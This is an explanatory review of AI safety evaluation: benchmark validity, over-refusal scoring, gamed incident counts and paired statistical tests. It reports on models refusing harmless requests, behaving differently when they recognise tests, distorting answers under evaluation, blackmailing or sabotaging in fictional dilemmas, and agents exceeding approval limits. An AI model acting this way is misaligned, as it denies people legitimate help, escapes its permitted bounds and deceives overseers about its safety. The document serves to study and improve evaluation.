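| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Plain average | Average after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 75 | 70 |
| B | 70% | 80% | 75 | 45 |
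| C | 100% | 0% | 50 | 100 |

Model C refuses every request and gets a perfect score after the reversal. The plain average ranks it last, as most users would, and rates A and B as equal. Rating them equal means treating the refusal of a harmless request as exactly as bad as an answer to a harmful one. Hardly anyone would accept that for requests about building weapons, but when a parent urgently needs the right dose, a refusal could itself do harm.

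Correlations can't determine how much weight each of the two errors should get. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any average. They call the unreversed composite incoherent, which seems too strong. It can sensibly summarize a trade-off if readers know the weights, even though it doesn't measure a single property.

### Is "harmful refusal" a single property?

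*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examines whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain a model's HarmBench score. Four of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety seem to target that tendency. The average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three of them, so the researchers could use only HarmBench, where it was 67%. They ran two tests on 81 models' answers to 398 prompts.

One test was to hide a fifth of the answers and predict them from the rest. If there is only one tendency, a statistical model with one ability should predict about as well as a model with several. The best one-ability model gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 72% (the geometric mean implied by the published log-loss, a measure of prediction error). A model with three abilities reached 77% and did better in all five random splits of the data. Its abilities correspond to direct requests, requests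 set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model with seven abilities, one for each subject area, was hardly better than the one with three.

The copyright prompts make up a quarter of the total. Whether a model reproduces a protected text probably depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a request as dangerous. Two models could respond identically to every dangerous request and still score 10 points apart if one's pass rate on the copyright prompts is 40 percentage points lower.

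Without the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. Abilities on direct and contextual requests also correlate at 0.785. So "harmful refusal" is not strictly one property, but dropping the copyright prompts would remove much of the problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues appear to have dropped them, since they kept only 296 HarmBench prompts.

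The other test compared developers. If a single tendency to refuse explains all the results, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any prompt, whoever built them. The researchers matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal ability and found 13 prompts on which the two companies' models still differed by more than chance would explain. When they scored the three types of prompt separately, only one such prompt remained.

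This suggests that most of the 13 differences arose because the overall score mixed several abilities. There may still be real differences between the companies, because the separate scores come from the same prompts that the test examines and can absorb such differences. Models from one company also tend to be similar, which may have inflated the original count of 13. All the results depend on two AI judges, since a reply passed only if both gave it full marks.

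### Agent benchmarks that disagree

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one safety benchmark for AI agents can substitute for another, using results for 18 models on three benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. In InjecAgent, the agent reads material that contains an attacker's hidden instructions. In AgentHarm, the agent receives requests to carry out harmful tasks with several steps.

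The rankings differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it isn't competent enough to do damage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found that agent benchmarks rank models differently. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but which benchmark a developer relies on could change which model they choose.

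Small samples can also produce false patterns. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between safety on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records on R-Judge, which suggested a trade-off. The correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

R-Judge's main metric has a more basic flaw. It is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds):

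F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five, unlike the program, have some ability to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

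Models with opposite faults can also get nearly the same F1 score. o3-mini labels 97% of the harmless records correctly but misses almost half of the unsafe ones, and its F1 is 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B labels 96% of the harmless records unsafe, and its published results imply an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmless and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is barely above the 0.5 for the program that always answers "unsafe".

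### Safety or general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into the single score that captured the most variance between models, about 71%. They then calculated how strongly various safety benchmarks correlated with this capability score.

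Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers have used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability. The maths sections of the two main US college admission tests have a correlation of 0.82 with each other. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

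If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, a better score is poor evidence of progress on safety beyond what greater capability brings anyway. The benchmark can still be useful, since a chatbot that knows the right dose of a medicine is both more capable and safer. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

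How closely R-Judge scores correlate with results on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 for balanced accuracy but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless, using the same answers for both. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, which is another reason to distrust small samples.

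General knowledge also had no consistent relationship with behaviour in other tests. Across about 20 models, it correlated at +0.60 with success at retail tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail or leak, though the −0.44 correlation shrank to −0.16 in a group of 40.

Of these scores, AgentHarm has the best evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate. The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13. A good AgentHarm score is therefore some evidence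 that a model won't carry out harmful requests, but not that it will behave well when nobody asks for anything harmful. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their ranking is of little use to someone choosing a model now.

### What most benchmarks leave out

These problems matter more because most benchmarks cover only a narrow range of the situations in which harm occurs. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 143 (68%) rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply, and 170 (81%) test only for known risks that the designers defined in advance. Among the 40 agent benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every task could get full marks. Only four include usefulness in the score or test for over-refusal.

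Benchmarks also usually ignore how often each kind of request occurs in real use. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction, which multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. They illustrate it with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and with WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations:

| Category | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Not refused, per 100,000 queries |
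|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(The last column uses the paper's formula. The paper's printed values for the bottom two rows, equivalent to about 1,150 and 120, are inconsistent with that formula.) The rate at which the model fails to refuse is about seven times as high for sexual requests as for requests about self-harm, but the estimated number of unrefused requests is about 800 times as high. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, which is doubtful. It also leaves out severity, and one bad reply about self-harm may matter more than hundreds of sexual ones.

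Two models can have the same failure rate but very different estimates of potential harm. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of mental-health conversations with US teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT has about 20 times as many teenage users as Claude.

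### From scores to recorded harm

There is very little evidence on whether models with better benchmark scores go on to cause less harm. The title *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* suggests a direct comparison, but Jiao and colleagues ran no benchmarks. For each of their 1,331 incidents involving children, they coded the failure most directly involved:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
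| How people or organisations deployed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models isn't enough to anticipate the harms that reports about children most often describe. In one of their cases, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of girls in their school. The girls had never used the app, so a test of how it treats its users would have missed the harm to them. In another case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. Jiao and colleagues point out that no single message in such a relationship needs to cross a safety threshold, so a single-turn test could miss the danger.

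The 15% probably understates what model tests could catch, because Jiao and colleagues chose only one main failure per incident. For example, they count Snapchat's chatbot discussing unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds as mainly a deployment failure, although a benchmark with prompts from 13-year-olds could have revealed it. They treat their results as provisional because agreement between coders was moderate (an alpha of 0.67). The incidents also come largely from press reports, so the shares may be different among unreported harms.

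Even perfect coding of incidents would not show whether high-scoring models are involved in fewer of them. Researchers would also need benchmark scores and rates of harm per conversation for a range of products. The two nearest substitutes did not count injuries. In the British study, a chatbot's medical exam scores failed to predict how well people did with its help. OpenAI compared results on hard test prompts with flagged replies after release.

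Benchmark developers rarely learn how their scores relate to real use. Li and colleagues interviewed five of them. One said his team did not know whether anyone had adopted its benchmark, and only one regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. Those with industry experience said companies judge their deployed systems by user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour rather than by published benchmarks. These companies could compare benchmark scores with what happens in use, but they rarely share their internal evaluations.

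## How counts and scores are gamed

Safety scores and incident counts can affect a company's sales, reputation and legal obligations, so companies have reasons to improve them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a developer pays its staff a bonus when the chatbot scores better on a test of painkiller doses, or when fewer poisonings are reported. The staff could earn the bonus by making the advice safer. They could also earn it in three ways that leave just as many children poisoned:

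- They could change what the test measures without reducing harm, for example by training the chatbot on questions very like those in the test.
- They could change what gets recorded, for example by counting a poisoning only if the child spends a night in hospital.
- They could choose what to publish, for example by leaving out the tests on which the chatbot did badly.

All three can also happen without intent to mislead. Engineers who see a failure in a test try to fix it, and a lawyer who settles a claim in confidence may be protecting the victim's privacy. Penalties can deter deliberate gaming, but they do little about honest distortion, which misleads readers just as much. The evidence about honest distortion is also far better, because people who game a number on purpose rarely describe how they did it.

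### Training to the test

The crudest way to raise a refusal score is to refuse more of everything. On R-Judge, a program that always answers "unsafe" beats several real models. Averaging scores across benchmarks can reward the same behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks, of which five reward refusing harmful requests and only one penalises refusing harmless ones. If a stricter model gains 5 points on each of those five, loses 20 on that one and scores the same on the other two, its average still rises by 0.6 points.

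Training on cases that resemble the test is harder to notice. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe what happened when Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The test consisted of fictional dilemmas in which the model could pursue its goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation:

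| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None of these dilemmas | 22% |
| About 10,000 responses that avoid the misbehaviour | 15% |
| Responses that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much data of that kind | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in this test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Yet the last model would seem about 95% safer than the original if judged by this test alone.

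The researchers also tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This produced the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on the audit. The two models had nearly the same test score, so nobody could have told from the score which had improved more broadly.

The audits are simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show which model would have caused less harm in real use. Anthropic did train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training. The later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

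Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to one jailbreak. If the test represents a much broader problem, direct training can remove the warning sign and leave most of the problem in place.

A developer can also train a model on test questions by accident, because much training text comes from the web, where the questions for many benchmarks are published. According to surveys cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, this exposure can make a model seem better at handling new cases than it is.

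### When a model recognises the test

A score can also mislead because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can detect tests by giving them 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were tests. It reports the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

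These results show what models can do when someone asks, but not how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it acts on the answer. The real transcripts came from public collections, so scores might differ on a company's own traffic.

A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of this awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites similar internal measurements, which showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under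 1% of real conversations with Claude.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes were unsafe when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that difference, the test would report a rate of 36% instead of 39% if suspicion arose in a fifth of episodes, and 24% if it arose in all of them. But suspicion may be more common when the danger is obvious, and the model might have been careful in those episodes anyway. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model noted that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, then carried out the hazardous instruction.

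Experiments that alter a model's internal state give better evidence of cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more in some test scenarios, which suggests that recognizing the tests had been improving its score.

A model that recognizes a test can also score worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. A tester therefore can't correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score.

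Developers don't have to intend any of this. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of an open model that differ only by about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Statements about being tested were roughly twice as common in the later version.

A mitigation can also make models better at recognising tests. *The Evaluation Differential* gives the example of OpenAI's training against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that developers did not intend. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

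### Choosing what to publish

Stanford HAI reports that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while few publish results on safety, fairness and similar subjects. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. These findings don't show that companies are hiding bad results, because some may not have run the public tests. The industry developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed relied on internal evaluations instead. But one interviewee thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

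Selective publication can make chance variation look like progress. Suppose a new model is no safer than the old one, and its score on each of ten benchmarks is equally likely to rise or fall by chance. At least three scores will rise about 95% of the time. A company that publishes only three of the scores that rose will report nothing false, but readers will see improvement on every published test.

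A company can also choose flattering test conditions. In Stanford HAI's report, several leading models scored "good" or "very good" on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreak attempts.

### Lowering a count without reducing harm

The easiest way to change a count is to change the definition of an incident. If a chatbot's advice causes 100 poisonings and 5 of them lead to death or serious injury, a company can truthfully report either 100 or 5, depending on how it defines an incident. If it switched from the broad definition to the narrow one the next year, it would show a 95% fall with no change in harm. Reporting laws also set different thresholds.

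A longer reporting delay can also look like a fall in harm. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate and reach the record after one month. A count on 31 December will include 11 months of that year's incidents. If the delay grows to three months the next year, the count will include only nine months of incidents, an apparent fall of 18%. The missing incidents will be added later, but the company may already have announced an improvement.

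An incident that ends in a confidential settlement may never reach a public database. The parents of a poisoned child, for example, might accept money and agree not to discuss the case, and they may want the privacy as much as the company does. Outsiders can't easily tell how many such settlements there are.

Companies that look for harm can also end up with worse numbers than companies that don't:

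| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 100 | 200 |
| Share that the company finds | 80% | 20% |
| Events reported | 80 | 40 |

Company B causes twice as much harm as Company A but reports half as many incidents. If B then halves its harm and searches as thoroughly as A, its count will double from 40 to 80. A regulator that ranked companies by these counts would reward B for searching less thoroughly. Crash counts for driver-assistance systems already have this problem, because carmakers with better data links learn of more crashes.

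### What companies tell investors

US securities law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks they might prefer to leave out, and companies may be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how well these disclosures cover the harms that AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types.

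For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether its filings mentioned that type of risk:

| Risk type appears in filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed that type of risk. That month, changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in its filings before or after. Across the whole sample, filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported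 fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents.

The missing half is not evidence of widespread concealment. The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a harm that costs the company nothing may not qualify. Allmendinger and colleagues say a missing disclosure is not necessarily a violation. Seven incidents involved a risk that later disappeared from the filings, four of them after companies had settled lawsuits, but the researchers don't think the incidents prompted the removals.

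The 50% also depends on how closely a disclosure has to match an incident. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the missing share would be 42%, and if a disclosure of any AI harm counted, it would be 26%. But even the detailed matching is generous, since a vague warning about a company's AI products can count. The incidents come from databases that rely on the press, and the sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

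The missing share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this may be less of an improvement than it seems. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity, where companies' risk disclosures used to be associated with later breaches. After the regulator issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose such risks whatever their exposure, and the association weakened. The same could happen with AI disclosures. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its text in a way that referred to the technology, product or harm involved.

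### Defences

Keeping test questions private prevents a model from memorising them. It would not have prevented the problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, because the researchers trained on new dilemmas of the same kind, not on the test itself. To detect that problem, a tester needs situations that differ from the training data, like those in Anthropic's audits. Private questions may also look like a test to the model.

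Outside testers have less reason to leave out bad results. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which AI providers narrowed the gaps between their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Outside testers can also refuse to give a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe one that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's output contained such frequent references to being tested that the results were unreliable. But having an outsider run a test doesn't by itself make it harder for the model to recognise.

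An auditor can check how a company produces its incident counts. Suppose the auditor reads a random sample of complaints to a chatbot company and finds 50 injuries, of which the company had recorded 20. The company is recording about 40% of the injuries that people complain about. If the auditor repeats this every year, readers can tell whether a falling count reflects fewer injuries or worse recording. The auditor won't find victims who never complained. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would create a record of some cases that companies now settle quietly.

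Rewarding disclosure could reduce the penalty for companies that look harder for incidents. Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, plus a voluntary database for anonymous reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Some evidence from other industries suggests that publicity reduces harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But operators also have more reason to record fewer injuries once investors see the figures, so any such result needs a check that injuries were recorded as fully as before. Regulators could also give companies credit for finding their own incidents, and compare companies only on harms that each has searched for in the same way.

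Publishing a measure of usefulness alongside a measure of harm is a simple way to guard against indiscriminate refusal. A chatbot that stops answering parents' dosage questions will cause fewer poisonings, but it will also answer far fewer questions. Reporting both numbers shows this trade-off, but not what happened to the parents who got no answer.

### Detecting unusual answer patterns

Exam boards use person-fit statistics, which measure how unusual a candidate's pattern of answers is, to look for cheating. Suppose a model of a certain ability has a 90% chance of passing an easy prompt, 50% for a medium one and 10% for a hard one. The chance that it passes the first two and fails the hard one is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 40.5%. The chance that it fails the easy one and passes the other two is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5%. Both patterns give a score of two out of three, but the second is 81 times less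 likely.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a standard version of this statistic:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / SD(l)

Here l is the log probability of the model's actual answers, E(l) is its expected value at the model's estimated ability, and SD(l) is its standard deviation. A very low value means the pattern of answers is suspicious.

To test the method, the researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every prompt, and others only for their weakest category of harm or when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers then tried to identify the distorted results from the answers to 196 HarmBench prompts, with the threshold set so that it would wrongly flag 10% of genuine models.

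The statistic detected 80% to 100% of selective distortion, depending on how the researchers worded the instruction. When the models were cautious on every prompt, it detected only 35%. That is unsurprising, because a model that refuses more prompts of every kind produces much the same pattern as one that is always strict.

The researchers compared each model's estimated ability with its past results to catch uniform distortion. With both checks, they caught between 94% and 97% of all three kinds of distortion. But the second check requires trustworthy past results, and it would also flag a model that had really become safer, so someone still has to find out why a flagged model's behaviour changed.

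If 5 of 100 models distort their answers selectively and the first check catches 90% of them, it will flag four or five of those models and nine or ten honest ones. About two-thirds of the flags will be false, so a flag is a reason to test a model again but doesn't prove cheating. The experiment also used only models that were told to distort their answers. A model trained to distort its answers might vary them in less obvious ways, and nobody has yet shown that these statistics would detect it.

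## Comparing a system before and after a change on the same test

Suppose a developer changes a chatbot to make its painkiller advice safer and wants to know whether the change worked. The quickest check is a paired design, in which the old and new versions each answer the same test questions once, with the same wording, settings and grader. The developer then looks at the questions where the grader judged the two answers differently.

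*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test a change that makes models faster. Many open models contain dozens of small subnetworks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each word or piece of a word. Running even fewer saves time, but companies usually check only that the answers stay accurate. *SafeStart* tested whether models refused 472 harmful requests, sent both plainly and inside jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 3, an AI grader from Meta, labeled every reply safe or harmful.

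When the model Qwen3-30B ran four experts instead of eight, its harmful replies to plain requests rose from 6 (1.27%) to 12 (2.54%):

| | Four experts: safe | Four experts: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight experts: safe** | 458 | 8 |
| **Eight experts: harmful** | 2 | 4 |

### McNemar's test

The 462 prompts with the same verdict both times can't show which version is worse, so McNemar's test uses only the 10 that flipped. If the change made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction:

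p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 112 / 1,024 = 0.109

The numbers 1, 10 and 45 are how many ways there are to get zero, one and two flips in the rarer direction. Ten coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about one time in nine, so the evidence that the change raised the rate is weak. There is also no good evidence that the change is safe, because the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0 to 2.5 percentage points. The true rate may be the same as before or three times as high.

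A test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to get a p-value below 0.05. The original model failed on six prompts, so a mitigation would have to fix all six and break nothing for the test to detect an improvement.

Pairing helps because prompts differ in difficulty. Almost any model fails on some of them, and in an unpaired comparison one version may get more of those by chance. Under a jailbreak that forbids refusals, Qwen2-57B gave harmful replies to 45.3% of requests when it ran eight experts and 49.6% when it ran five. Both versions were given the same 472 prompts and differed on only 48 of them, with 34 replies changing to harmful and 14 changing to harmless, which gives p = 0.0055. If the percentages had come from two separate sets of 472 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.19. An unpaired test would need about five times as many prompts to be as precise. *Resolution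 Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller median gain, a factor of 2.15, across 40 pairs of models. The gain is probably larger for two versions of one model because they agree more often.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest change that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(share of prompts that flip / number of prompts)

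For the Qwen3 comparison, this is about 1.9 percentage points, more than the observed rise of 1.27. If 5% of prompts flip, detecting a change of one point takes about 3,900 prompts. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) also concludes that detecting a one-point difference takes thousands of cases.

McNemar's test can miss changes that cancel out. When Qwen1.5-MoE ran three experts instead of four, 14 replies to plain requests changed from harmless to harmful and 14 changed the other way. The net change was zero, but 28 replies had changed, compared with only nine when the original model was rerun. In simulations, *Instability Floors* (2026) found that the test had almost no power to detect effects that go in opposite directions on different cases. A developer should therefore read the changed replies as well as count them, because a version that stops insulting people but starts explaining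 how to make poison could get the same score.

### Rerunning the unchanged system

An unchanged model can give different results on the same test. This can happen even when the model is set to always choose the most likely next word, because processing prompts in different batches causes small rounding differences. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore reran each original model four times with the prompts in a new order.

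In the first rerun of Qwen3-30B on plain requests, one prompt's verdict changed in each direction. Across 84 rerun comparisons covering seven models, up to 12.5% of prompts changed verdict, and the harmful rate moved by as much as 2.75 points. Four of the 84 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. In one of those four, Qwen3-30B's harmful rate under a jailbreak fell by 1.48 points although the model had not changed, which is a larger change than the rise from 1.27% to 2.54%.

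If a test is run only once before a change, and that run happens to give an unusually high rate of harm, a fix that does nothing can appear to work. DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is not among those seven models, gave harmful replies to 37.5% of jailbreak prompts in its first run and 33.9% in its second. A developer who had made a useless fix between the two runs would have reported a fall of 3.6 points, with p = 0.0005. The other three reruns were also lower than the first, which suggests the first was unusually high. Comparing the new version with several runs of the old one guards against this error.

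### Repeated answers and related prompts

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so testing only one answer per prompt adds further noise. Potraghloo and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. The original model's harmful rate was 53.8%, 49.6% and 39.0%. Running fewer experts raised the rate by 17.2, 16.5 and 17.6 percentage points when both versions used the same seed. Comparing the original under the first seed with the changed version under the third would have shown a rise of less than 3 points.

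*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to variation in a model's answers from noise due to the choice of questions. Repeating each question reduces only the first kind. A test that collects ten answers to each of 100 questions still has only 100 questions, so an analyst should average the answers to each question before comparing versions.

Related prompts cause a similar problem. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether AI agents in simulated companies respect limits on what they may do. For example, a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400, but a recent notice has cut the supervisor's limit to 50,000. In one experiment, agents took the restricted action in 3.5% of runs (17 of 486) when the records showed it was not permitted, and in 10.3% (100 of 972) when the deciding record was missing.

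All those runs came from 27 tasks, which six models repeated three times. If every run were independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 6.8 points would be about 4.3 to 9.3. Zhao and Lin resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together, and got 1.9 to 13.0. The wider interval is right because four privacy tasks produced 61 of the 100 restricted actions with missing records. Without those four tasks, the difference shrinks to 1.8 points and its interval includes zero.

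### Graders that treat the versions differently

Using the same grader for both versions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both produce harmful replies half the time. A grader is right about 80% of each system's replies, but it reports harmful-reply rates of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This happens if it catches 90% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second.

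Differences of this kind affected the largest result in the SafeStart study. With fewer experts, Qwen1.5-MoE gave more harmful replies under a jailbreak. The rise was 18.4 points by Llama Guard 3's labels but 13.6 by human labels. The model also gave more vague or partial answers, most of which Llama Guard 3 counted as harmful. The grader's false alarms rose from 19.2% to 24.0% of prompts, which accounts for the gap. If the grader's error rates had stayed constant, it would have reported a rise of only about 9 points. The usual correction for classifier error therefore works only if the grader's error rates are measured separately for each version of the model.

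A change that damages the model can make a grader's ratings even less reliable. When Qwen3-30B ran only two experts, the share of replies to plain requests that Llama Guard 3 rated harmful rose by 30.3 points, while a second grader's rate rose by 1.5. Many of the replies were garbled, and the model's score on a maths test had fallen from 93% to 3%.

To check for this, people who don't know which version wrote a reply should label both replies wherever the verdict changed, plus a sample of the rest. Potraghloo and colleagues had two people label 587 replies from two models this way, and the labelers agreed on 97% of them.

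### Many comparisons and frozen plans

Potraghloo and colleagues tested seven models with three ways of presenting each request, which gave 21 main comparisons. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. They used Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/21, the next below 0.05/20, and so on until one fails. Ten changes passed, of which six were rises in harmful replies and four were falls. OLMoE's rise of 5.3 points had a p-value of 0.018, which would have passed if it were the only test, but it was the eleventh smallest and needed to be below 0.05/11, or 0.0045.

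A correction works only if the analyst hasn't chosen the comparisons after seeing the results. The usual safeguard is a frozen analysis plan, which fixes the prompts, the scoring and the main tests in advance. Zhao and Lin froze the tasks for their missing-records experiment at 05:24 UTC on 9 November 2026 and started the runs 17 minutes later. They changed the scoring rules during the runs and recorded the time of the change. They say the person who registered the change had not yet seen any results.

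They also disclosed departures from the plan for an earlier experiment, which tested whether agents behave more safely when a request names the check they should make. They replaced two GPT models that hardly ever failed with two Seed models, and ran two rounds instead of one. Replacing the models was sensible, since a model that never fails can't improve, but it means the results are for models with more room for improvement.

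On the harder tasks, the reminder raised safety by 2.3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 5.2. Zhao and Lin later found faults in four tasks. With those tasks removed, the effect was 3.0 points and the interval, 0.6 to 5.7, no longer included zero. They reported both results but kept the planned one as the main result. A reader who saw only the second analysis would have had no reason to doubt the effect.

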